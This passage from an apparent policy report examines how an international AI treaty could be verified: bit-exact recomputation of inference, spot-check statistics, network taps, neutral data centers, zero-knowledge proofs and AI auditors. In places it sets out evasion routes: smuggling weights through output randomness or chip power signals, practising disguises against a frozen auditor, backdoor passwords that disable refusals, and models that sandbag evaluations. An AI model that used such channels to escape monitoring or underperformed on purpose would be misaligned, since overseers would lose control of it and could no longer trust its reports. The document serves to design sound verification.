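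That limit leaves little room to hide data in a single answer, but the total across a data center is large. Cankaya and colleagues apply it to a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. About 40 million bits per second would remain unexplained, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cheater controls every output of a fully occupied cluster. A cheater who controlled a tenth of the outputs would need about a month.

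In June 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. When Cankaya repeated the same requests with standard, unmodified software, the results matched to the last bit as long as the chip model, the software and the number of requests in the batch stayed the same. Results also matched between two cards of the same model rented from different cloud companies. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Results were truly unpredictable only with certain compressed models, whose software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived.

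Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how Nvidia's chips round numbers, and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. Such a model consists mainly of two alternating kinds of block. For the simpler kind, the program reproduced every intermediate number from four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and the H100. For the more complicated kind, it matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared in a test with 4,000 tokens of text. A verifier could therefore check an answer exactly without owning the operator's type of chip or trusting anyone else's chips.

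The operator has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it adds one number to the log for each pass through the model. An earlier method, which forced the software to give the same result whatever the batch size, slowed the chips by about 20 percent.

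Rounding errors can help the verifier detect undeclared requests. If an operator declares a batch of 32 requests and secretly adds a thirty-third, the rounding errors in the other 32 results will usually change. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says that its V4 models run on software that gives the same result for any batch size, with little slowdown. Such software makes recomputation easier but removes this clue, so a treaty might have to require software whose rounding still depends on batch size.

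These results cover much less than a treaty would need. Frontier models are far larger than the models tested, and most have a different structure, although Cankaya found no part of that structure that the program could not in principle imitate. The program does not cover Huawei's or Google's chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Google's make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Until someone extends the method, inspectors could check each country's Nvidia chips more precisely than its other chips, and either government might be tempted to run its sensitive work on those other chips.

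The experiments covered only inference. The most important gap is training, since most of the proposed limits apply to it. Training adds a stage that works out how to change each weight, and some of the software for that stage adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya cites DeepSeek's report as evidence that frontier developers already prefer them. For now, a verifier who repeats a segment of training as Shavit proposed would have to insist on the predictable software or tolerate small differences in the results.

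### How many records to check

A large data center handles too many requests for anyone to recompute them all. The formula used earlier for missing chips, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also gives the probability that n random checks will find at least one illicit workload, where f is the illicit share of the workloads. If 0.1 percent of the workloads are illicit, the probability for 3,000 checks is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent.

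The calculation assumes that every workload leaves a record, that the verifier chooses at random, and that a check never misses a violation. If checks detect only half of the illicit workloads they examine, the verifier needs about 6,000 checks. If a workload leaves no record because it avoided the taps, no number of checks will find it. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 0.1 percent of honest records fail because of technical faults, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, as many as the real violations they would be expected to find. Exact recomputation is valuable partly because it should make such failures rarer.

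A treaty would probably limit the size of a training run rather than the share of work that is illicit. If one record covers what one chip did in one day, a site with 100,000 H100s produces 36.5 million records a year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization would take up about 290,000 of them, or 0.8 percent.

| Hidden training run | Share of the site's yearly records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
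|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79% | 2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.79% | about 380 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.079% | about 3,800 |

A low cap therefore requires many more checks than a high one. A large stock of chips also requires more checks, because a hidden run of a given size is a smaller share of the total. The five largest American owners of AI compute have at least 12 times as much as all Chinese companies together. If the two governments agreed to the same number of checks on each side, a hidden run in the American companies' data centers could be 12 times as large as one in China and be no more likely to be detected. Giving both governments equal assurance would require more checks in the United States.

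The checks themselves are affordable. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, counting only the weights in use. Cankaya takes 3,200 answers from a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, with an average of 6,000 tokens in each request and answer together:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 could do this in under three hours. Imitating another chip's rounding on ordinary processors is slower, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but about 30 processors could still finish the sample within a day. Cankaya's most pessimistic case has ten times as many answers and much longer texts, and would need nearly 3,000 processors, which is still a small installation compared with the data center being checked.

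Checking training takes more computation because a single step involves the whole model and a great deal of text. For the one-trillion-weight model described earlier, a step with 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 16 times as much as that entire sample of answers. But checking 3,000 such steps would take only 0.15 percent as much computation as the training run.

### What the equipment would cost, and who is building it

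Taps on the outer connection are cheap because little data passes through it. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips serving a chatbot sends out 385,000 tokens per second. With the formatting around each token, that comes to less than one gigabit per second, about as much as a fast home internet connection. A data center with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic and estimates that the taps would require about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data center built on the same type of equipment, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add less than 0.01 percent.

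That figure covers only materials, not installation, guards, the sealed room or the storage of records. Storage alone could cost far more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips might have to keep 1,260 petabytes of output a year, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Their estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and compression would greatly reduce it, but even the full amount is below 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Taps inside the building would add an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 percent for the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the links between chips.

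Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. No one has yet shown that the equipment works against a determined state. Germany's stock exchange has used 60 similar devices to record its network traffic, and armed forces use related hardware on classified networks. These precedents are encouraging, but a trader hiding a transaction is a much weaker opponent than a government with its own chip laboratories. Cankaya and colleagues have so far simulated part of their device in software, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical outer link carries 100 gigabits per second. They think a small team could build a working demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers.

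Some of the engineering has begun. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared different types of tap and is now investigating whether a glass splitter leaves enough light for the fastest links inside a data center. The answer will help determine whether taps on those links could be installed quickly and at a realistic cost. Amodo has also run experiments with filling a machine's memory, which Cankaya describes as early-stage.

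The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judges that no AI verification technology is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The consortium would fund research teams and give them access to test hardware, which few can afford on their own. A rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

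IFP's most useful idea is probably a contest between cheaters and inspectors. Each team would receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it, and install its own verification equipment. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The consortium would also coordinate building a pilot data center to test whether the separate parts work together at an acceptable cost. American intelligence agencies would help look for ways to evade the checks.

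The same plan calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust tools from such a program if their own engineers had never had a chance to attack the tools. IFP suggests using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, and its contest would be open to national AI institutes, companies and others. Inviting a Chinese team would be an inexpensive way to test whether equipment designed for states that distrust each other can withstand an attack by one of them.

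## Keeping inspection from revealing secrets

Inspection equipment that a hostile government cannot fool may still reveal far more than whether the state is keeping the treaty. States have refused inspections for this reason even when they had nothing forbidden to hide. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The inspections never convinced the outside world that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

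### How much openness an agreement needs, and how much it can bear

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. A more familiar explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. They find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states so rarely give their rivals enough access to end that fear.

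In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward compliance. It withdraws the reward if it detects an attempt to arm, or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. If delay costs little, cheating does not pay as long as the monitors' chance of detecting an attempt in each period is at least

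[p(G − B) − c] / [(1 − p)B]

where p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in that period, G the gain from success compared with punishment, B the saving from the agreement, and c the cost of the effort. Suppose G is 50, B is 10 and c is 1. If p is 10 percent, the monitors need a 33 percent chance of detecting each attempt. If the state can work twice as fast, so that p is 20 percent, they need 88 percent.

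More access raises the chance of detecting a violation, but it also teaches the monitoring state things it could use in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state knows this and refuses to allow that much access. If the limit is a detection chance of 60 percent, the slower state in the example can still reach an agreement, with a detection chance between 33 and 60 percent, but the faster state cannot.

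The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow as much monitoring as its rival wanted. Better ways of protecting secrets could therefore help a treaty as much as better ways of catching cheats. But this result assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That is doubtful for AI, because a state can open every data center it has declared and still be unable to prove that it has no others.

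Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in two other periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. The two sides accepted inspections only where they judged the risk mild, as they eventually did for the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

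The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. Changes of leadership and social unrest can also make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

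### How far AI data centers fit the pattern

Some technologies make the conflict worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

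By the 1970s, long-range missiles were easy to tell from space rockets and had few other uses, so the superpowers could agree on limits. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but both are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Ships have many uses, but a warship is recognizable from a distance, so inspectors rarely need to go aboard. Almost no agreements cover technologies such as drones and cyber weapons, which are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

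The chips in an AI data center can work on a weapons program in the morning and a chatbot in the afternoon without any change to the building. Companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces may all use the same cluster. In War on the Rocks, Daley compares this with biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is inconclusive because they left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support weapons. They expect that most of what they excluded would also be widely used and hard to tell apart, and no international agreement limits any of it. However, they think states had little to gain from limiting those technologies. States would have much to gain from limiting AI if it is as dangerous as treaty advocates believe.

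How well data centers fit also depends on what the treaty restricts. A hardware cap applies equally to military and civilian chips, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Under a training cap, inspectors only have to distinguish large training runs from other work. A ban on military uses would put data centers firmly in the dead zone.

States can also keep their other secrets away from the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises governments not to put AI data centers next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections will cause less alarm. Missiles were easier to monitor for a similar reason, because the superpowers buried them in silos on isolated ranges that looked nothing like a space-launch center. A cluster used only for frontier training, in its own building, would be much easier to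 open to a rival than a cloud data center serving many government customers.

### What a verifier could learn

The secrets at risk range from the address of a building to the finished model.

| Secret | How verification could expose it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of AI chips | A registry of sites, or timed signals from the chips | Plan an attack, sabotage or a cyber operation |
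| Bottlenecks | Records of outages, repairs, power supply and network connections | Aim sabotage or export controls at the weakest point |
| Pace of research | Dates and sizes of training runs | Predict the next model, or how fast the state could expand in a crisis |
| Training methods | Code, network traffic or repeated segments of a run | Copy them and train better models with the same chips |
| Model weights | Snapshots of chip memory, or records opened for a check | Run the model without paying to train it |

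The locations of data centers can be sensitive, even though a large one is hard to hide. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Armed forces that come to depend on AI chips will not want an enemy to know where all the chips are.

For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest small data centers in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal a container, and its owner could then move it to a secret place. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had tampered with the chips, through a network that the owner controls and that disguises where the signal comes from. The other state could still locate the container by setting off a few small earthquakes or electromagnetic pulses in different places and working out its position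 from when the sensors registered them. Less precise sensors and deliberately blurred timings would make this harder. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

A disclosure does little harm if the rival already has the information. Beijing would probably learn less about America from a registry than Washington would learn about China, because public permits already reveal the locations of many American data centers. The state with the better models has more to lose if training methods and weights are revealed.

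Daley thinks inspectors should have to do more than promise to ignore collateral information. His proposed requirement, *filterability*, is that the regime separate evidence of compliance from everything else, both technically and institutionally, and that the inspected state be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for frontier compute against a rival government. Each method below comes closer to filterability than the one before it, but is less ready for use.

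### Managed access and confidential computing

Under *managed access*, the host and the inspectors agree beforehand on what the inspectors may see. The inspectors might enter only certain rooms, at announced times and with an escort, after the host has covered any irrelevant equipment. Microsoft and Huawei already do something similar when they let government officials examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

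Managed access works well for checking seals, cables and serial numbers, because inspectors don't need to see any data. It is much riskier if they have to read training code, because they can remember what they read even if the host searches them on their way out.

*Confidential computing* replaces the inspector with a program that both sides read beforehand. The chip running the program shields its data from outside access, including by the people who run the machine, and signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. Each side supplies its secret data in encrypted form, and the chip releases only the result. A foreign regulator could test a developer's model this way without receiving the model or revealing the test questions. Nvidia's H100 and some newer chips already have this feature.

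Harack describes a trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, without any of them seeing the others' data. He concludes that companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today. The trial is good evidence that data can stay private on both sides of a test, which matters because most earlier thinking about inspection focused only on protecting the inspected party's secrets. But the participants were cooperating, so the trial did not establish what would happen if one of them were a government trying to steal the others' data.

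Companies designed confidential computing for ordinary business, and Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because the United States or China might well break it if they tried hard. A state that holds the chips can attack them physically, and may be able to extract data or change what the program does. Harack and colleagues also cite evidence that secrets can leak through a chip's power use if someone measures it a thousand times a second. The chip's own signature serves as proof that everything is in order, so Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia, or American officials would have to trust Huawei.

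### A data center under joint control

To protect state secrets, Harack and colleagues propose moving the checking to a *neutral data center* that both states would inspect and guard. It would preferably be in a country not closely aligned with either.

Suppose China wants to know whether an American developer kept a training run below the cap and left weapons research out of the training data. The run takes place in an American data center whose hardware both states have inspected. During the run, equipment there uses network taps, confidential computing or both to produce cryptographic commitments to the code, data and intermediate results. If it uses both, a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems. China keeps a copy of the commitments.

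When a check is due, the developer encrypts the records and sends them to the neutral data center. If the site has no outside connection, one courier can bring the drives and another can bring the keys. China sends its tests, also encrypted. The computers first check the records against China's copy of the commitments. They then run China's tests on the records, report only the agreed result to both governments, and erase the rest.

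In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves the building unless both states agree. Each state might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacks the site. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting the site would give a country much power, particularly if several countries had such sites and none could gain concessions by threatening to close its own.

Like the American records, China's tests need protection. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass the tests without addressing what they are meant to check. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves, because tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons draw on considerable knowledge of those weapons.

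Secret tests, however, renew the inspected state's worry that inspection will expose its secrets. A test presented as a search for weapons research could instead reveal whether the developer uses a particular training method. Harack and colleagues would therefore let both sides read the program that runs the tests and hide only some of the tests' content. The inspected state could run its own checks on the hidden part, in the same building and under the same secrecy. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that these checks may never be perfect, but expect them to make a dishonest test much harder to devise.

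When an automatic test gives an unclear result, a human assessor could enter the neutral data center, study the records, and send out a single yes or no. Harack and colleagues mention that the signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides watch from a distance. The assessor would still know the secrets afterwards. One of the milder precautions against leaks is to ban the assessor from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. The most extreme is to have the assessor live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases, but perhaps worth keeping for a dispute that would otherwise end the agreement.

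Construction of a neutral data center could plausibly begin now, in their view, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They do not know of any civilian AI data center that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A neutral data center would be an unusually tempting target because it would hold secrets from both sides. Cutting it off from outside networks would make theft harder, but would also make it harder for the two governments to monitor the site. Some work there may be impossible to verify. A model that used the internet while running could have sent data out or taken data in, and testing the stored records might not establish what happened.

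If states came to trust such a place, they could also train models there, and the records would never have to leave the building. A state that abandoned the treaty would risk losing the chips it had installed. That risk would make commitments more credible, but it might also make governments hesitate to put much of their computing power there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move their chips gradually and in step with each other.

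### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the inspected state could keep its records and give the verifier a mathematical proof that a statement about them is true. The proof would reveal nothing else.

Nuclear disarmament offers a physical precedent, because an inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed doing this by sending a beam of neutrons through the object to an array of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in between. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to bring a real warhead's reading up to a fixed total.

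Suppose the total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at a certain spot, so the host loads the detector there with 700. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through at that spot produces a count of 1,100 there.

The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the object and which to use with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the host has adjusted one set to suit a fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspector uses that set with the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. Over ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls below one in a thousand.

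This method relies on comparing a warhead with one that everyone accepts as real. A training run has no such reference, because each one is different. A developer would instead have to prove that a very long calculation followed the declared rules, which has so far been much too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a frontier run makes millions of passes through a much larger model. Existing systems also use exact arithmetic, whereas the chips round their results, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

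Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid most of this overhead. Before training, the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to the dataset, the model's structure and the starting weights. During the run, the chips commit to some of their intermediate results, and network taps commit to the data passing between machines. An auditor then picks steps at random. The developer repeats the calculation for each step on its own machines and produces a zero-knowledge proof that samples of the result, including their rounding, match all the commitments. The auditor never sees the weights, the data or the model's structure.

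Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these measures would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that pays for making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. The estimate is based partly on measurements with a model of 7 billion weights on eight H100s, and it excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They expect that a proof of concept could take about three years, and new chips designed for verification six to ten. They also list 13 unsolved research problems, so three years seems optimistic.

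Even this design requires some trust in hardware. Without a tap or another independent witness, a developer could commit to a consistent set of records for a run that never took place. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If a treaty adopted this version unchanged, inspectors could verify how Meta trained Llama 3.1 but not how Chinese developers trained DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large mixture-of-experts models.

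A zero-knowledge proof also needs a precisely defined statement, such as "This run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP", once the parties have agreed how to count. A claim about intent, such as "Nobody intends to use this model for weapons research", is not defined precisely enough to prove this way. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether zero-knowledge proofs can answer most of the questions that matter for governing AI.

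### How much a short answer gives away

However a state protects its records, the verifier has to receive some answer. One way to compare methods of protection is to count the bits in that answer. A yes or no takes one bit, and a number with 256 possible values takes eight.

| What the verifier receives | Bits per year |
|---|---|
| One yes or no a month for each cluster | 12 |
| One 8-bit reading of a cluster's utilization every hour | 70,080 |
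| An 8-bit reading of one chip's power use 1,000 times a second | About 250 billion |
| For comparison: the weights of a model with one trillion weights | 16 trillion |

The hourly readings come to less than nine kilobytes, so nobody could steal a model through them, but they would show when each large training run began, crashed or ended. The power readings are more dangerous because planted software could vary the chips' power use to spell out the model's weights. In principle, the readings from 64 chips could transmit the entire model this way within a year. Harack and colleagues point out that readings averaged over many chips and longer periods do not carry the same risk.

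The 12 bits are an upper limit, because a predictable answer conveys little information. If 99 percent of the answers are yes, a year of answers carries only about one bit by the standard measure.

This holds only if the question stays the same. A verifier who could choose a new question each month based on the last answer could use the 12 answers to distinguish 4,096 possibilities, enough to determine the number of chips in a cluster of up to 100,000 to within about 25. A verifier could do the same with secret tests, which is another reason for the inspected state to insist on checking them.

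A low cap also requires more frequent answers. At a site with 100,000 H100s, monthly answers would be frequent enough for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but too infrequent for a cap of 10²⁴, which the site could reach in seven hours. Hourly answers would be frequent enough for the lower cap, but they would add up to 8,760 bits a year. Negotiators who choose a stricter limit on training must therefore accept either more disclosure or later warning.

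Daley objects that even sparse results may eventually reveal secrets. A series of reports that each reveal almost nothing could together show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Gaps in the reports could show how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements, scientific papers and chip deliveries to work out when the next model is due or how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power. The other state can store everything it receives, so the inspected state has to consider what future AI systems may infer from it as well as what today's analysts can.

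Careful design would remove some of these clues. If the verifier received a report after every training run, the dates alone would reveal the pace of research. Reporting on the first of each month would avoid this. Commitments can cause the same problem. A verifier that receives one hash for each piece of network traffic can count the hashes and see when the data center is busy. The equipment could instead combine each hour's hashes into one and send it on the hour. A state could also give a single answer for all its clusters, but if the answer were "no", the inspectors would not know where to look.

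None of this fully answers Daley, because nobody can list in advance every inference a later system might draw. A promise to delete old results would not help much either, since a government could secretly keep a copy. The risk is also unequal, because if both states receive the same 12 answers, the one with better AI and better intelligence to combine with those answers will learn more.

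## Using AI to verify without building the AI the treaty restricts

Better AI would also help an inspector learn more from a data center's records. Some of the designs described above count on this, because they have an AI auditor judge whatever a simple program cannot. That invites an objection, which can be called the *circularity argument*:

Premise 1: Inspectors can check some rules only by applying expert judgment to more material than human experts could read.

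Premise 2: An AI with that judgment would be close to the AI that the treaty restricts.

Conclusion: The verification regime would have to build the restricted AI, or exempt somebody's from the rules.

If both states built the AI auditor together, they would be creating the kind of AI they had agreed not to build. If one state supplied it, that state would own an advanced model that the treaty denied to its rival.

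Human experts could do more of the reading than premise 1 suggests, because inspectors need only a sample. Cankaya's sample of 3,200 chatbot exchanges comes to 19.2 million tokens, or about 14.4 million words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need 1,000 hours, so 25 people could read it all in a working week. But the inspected state would be very unlikely to allow this, because each reader would leave knowing its secrets. A better reason for using AI is that the inspected state can have it erased afterwards, which is equally easy for less capable models.

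Whether premise 2 holds depends on the treaty. A cap on training forbids making new models above a certain size but lets everyone keep running existing ones. Using an auditor that existed when the treaty took effect would be allowed, however capable it was. The circularity argument is a serious problem only if the treaty also restricts running capable models, or if verification needs a better model than anyone has.

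### What each task demands

Sorting satellite images is the least demanding task for AI. The program that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its small sample only had to recognize buildings. By the rule of thumb for text models, training an image model with 300 million weights on 10 billion small patches of photographs would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the lowest reporting threshold among the proposals compared earlier.

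Power data are harder to classify because a state can disguise its power use. Scher and Thiergart think a classifier might still work if the developer briefly opened its code to inspectors. The classifier could then learn from correctly labeled examples of the kind of work it would later have to recognize.

A model that recognizes cooling fans or power patterns cannot write software or plan an attack, but its owner could also use it to look for radar stations. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that the inspected state may respond to better analysis by handing over less data, so a technically stronger monitor could make an agreement harder to reach.

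Reading code and records takes broader ability, but companies already have AI agents that do similar work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* notes that companies constantly save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could get permission to read these logs and the company's internal messages, and direct the company's own agents, or outside ones they trust, to search them for possible violations. This seems realistic for a first search in a company that cooperates, but an agent the company controls would be a poor choice for finding what the company wants to hide.

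An AI auditor that reads code well enough to follow an unfamiliar training method could probably also help improve that method. If a treaty banned the use of AI for AI research, the auditor would be able to do the banned work. However, the auditor could be an existing model, and inspectors could restrict what it was allowed to write.

Finding flaws in the verification equipment is the hard case because it takes the same skill an attacker uses. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that existing models already have some of this skill. Each state would want the best available AI to attack a network tap before anyone installed it, but a model that can find a flaw in a tap on a test bench can find the same flaw in one that is monitoring a data center. The model's owner could report the flaw or keep it secret.

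The regime cannot do without this skill, because cheaters will have it. Scher and Thiergart cite a study of data center security by Nevo and colleagues, which equates the most capable attackers to roughly 1,000 people working for years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Once AI systems match human experts, a top-priority state operation might instead use something like 100,000 AIs. Defenders could use AI to strengthen some of their methods, but hardware is slow to replace. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now to withstand superintelligence.

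Part of the search for flaws needs only a narrow tool. For example, one open problem Baker and colleagues list is how to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design. A program that compared the two would not need the ability to break into anything.

Harack and colleagues suggest paying bounties for reports of other flaws. If only the first person to register a flaw gets paid, anyone who finds one has a reason to report it at once, and raising the prize for later versions would encourage people to keep looking. This should work well for companies and academics, but an intelligence agency might value a secret way into a rival's data centers more than any plausible prize.

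Judging another model's capabilities is also difficult, partly because there is no agreed way to measure them. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart using physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI.

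An AI evaluator would have to set hard problems, get the model it is testing to do its best, and notice when that model was deliberately doing badly. It could check a program by running it, even if it couldn't write the program itself, but to judge a plan for a biological weapon it would need much of the dangerous knowledge. Scher and Thiergart think that an evaluator both states trusted would be very useful, but only if AI develops in favorable ways. They also point out that current tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do.

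The circularity argument is therefore weak for analyzing images and power data, and for much code reading. It is much stronger for finding flaws and judging dangerous capabilities, because a treaty might restrict the skills the auditor needs for those tasks.

### Rules and tools that need less judgment

Negotiators can avoid some of the problem by checking computations instead of capabilities. Harack and colleagues treat verification as checking whether computations followed the agreed rules, and think that a few years of serious effort could make this possible for data centers without speculative technology. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between checking that a model came from the declared training run and checking that it has the required properties. The first check mostly involves hashing and recomputation, which need no expert judgment.

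This reply is convincing for a compute cap, but it depends on choosing a rule that requires less of inspectors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out whether a technical rule addresses the real concern, and the answer can change as algorithms improve.

It also helps that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose someone has to color 25 dots with three colors so that no two connected dots match. There are almost 850 billion ways to color the dots, but checking a proposed coloring takes at most 300 comparisons.

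Language models have not always been good at even this kind of check. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, check proposed colorings for a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 dots. The model accepted only 14 percent of the correct colorings. Of all the colorings it accepted, 83 percent were correct. But if its reported accuracy of 35 percent covers all its answers, about 73 percent of the proposed colorings were correct, so the model's acceptance raised the chance that a coloring was correct only from about 73 to 83 percent.

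Newer models would presumably do much better, but even the same model succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colorings. Such a program needs only a few lines and, once correct, makes no mistakes. Two governments could have an AI write a checking program, ask their own engineers to read it, and then run it without any AI.

Machine-checked proofs apply the same idea to harder questions. An AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-understood program checks every step. A proof that passes is valid even if its author is dishonest or far more intelligent than the people relying on it. An inspected state could have its best model prove that a network tap's design sends out only hashes, and its rival could check the proof with that program, without needing a comparable model.

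But a proof about a design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Formal methods may also reveal more than the parties wanted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that model checking, a systematic search through a system's possible states, could uncover properties that the developers did not know about. A rival that took part in the work might learn something it could use to improve its own AI.

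### Narrow and frozen models

A *narrow* model can do only one job, such as sorting power readings. A *frozen* model may have broad abilities, but nobody changes it after the states agree on it and record its hash. Using a frozen model as the auditor gives neither state a lead if both hold a copy. It also needs no exemption from a training cap, because it has already been trained.

However, a cheater with a copy of the AI auditor can practice on it. Suppose each disguise for a forbidden program has a 0.1 percent chance of fooling the auditor. If the chances are independent, a cheater who tries 10,000 disguises in private is almost certain to find one that works, and can then submit only that one. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason why open models may be a bad choice, although the inspected state would want to examine the auditor before trusting it.

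The states could keep the auditor in the neutral data center and let both sides examine it only there. They could also agree on several different frozen models and choose one at random after the developer has submitted its code. A cheater would then have to fool all of them to be sure of escaping detection. Verifiers can recheck old records with newer auditors, as Cankaya proposes, but this requires someone to keep developing them.

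Frozen models may also fall behind the models used for cheating. A violator with a secret training program could use each new model to disguise the next one. The gap in capability between its newest model and the frozen auditor would grow for as long as the program stayed hidden.

States could also try to make ordinary models refuse to help with cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to follow agreed principles, including refusing to violate international agreements. This would matter more as AI replaced the engineers who might otherwise report a violation. They think this training is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for future ones.

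A government might not want models that put a treaty before the national interest. It could also add a secret password that switches the refusal off, or retrain the model later. To rule this out, inspectors would probably have to repeat parts of the training and confirm that the model in use was the one they had checked. They would then be doing most of the verification that the refusal was supposed to make easier.

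### Auditors that inspect and forget

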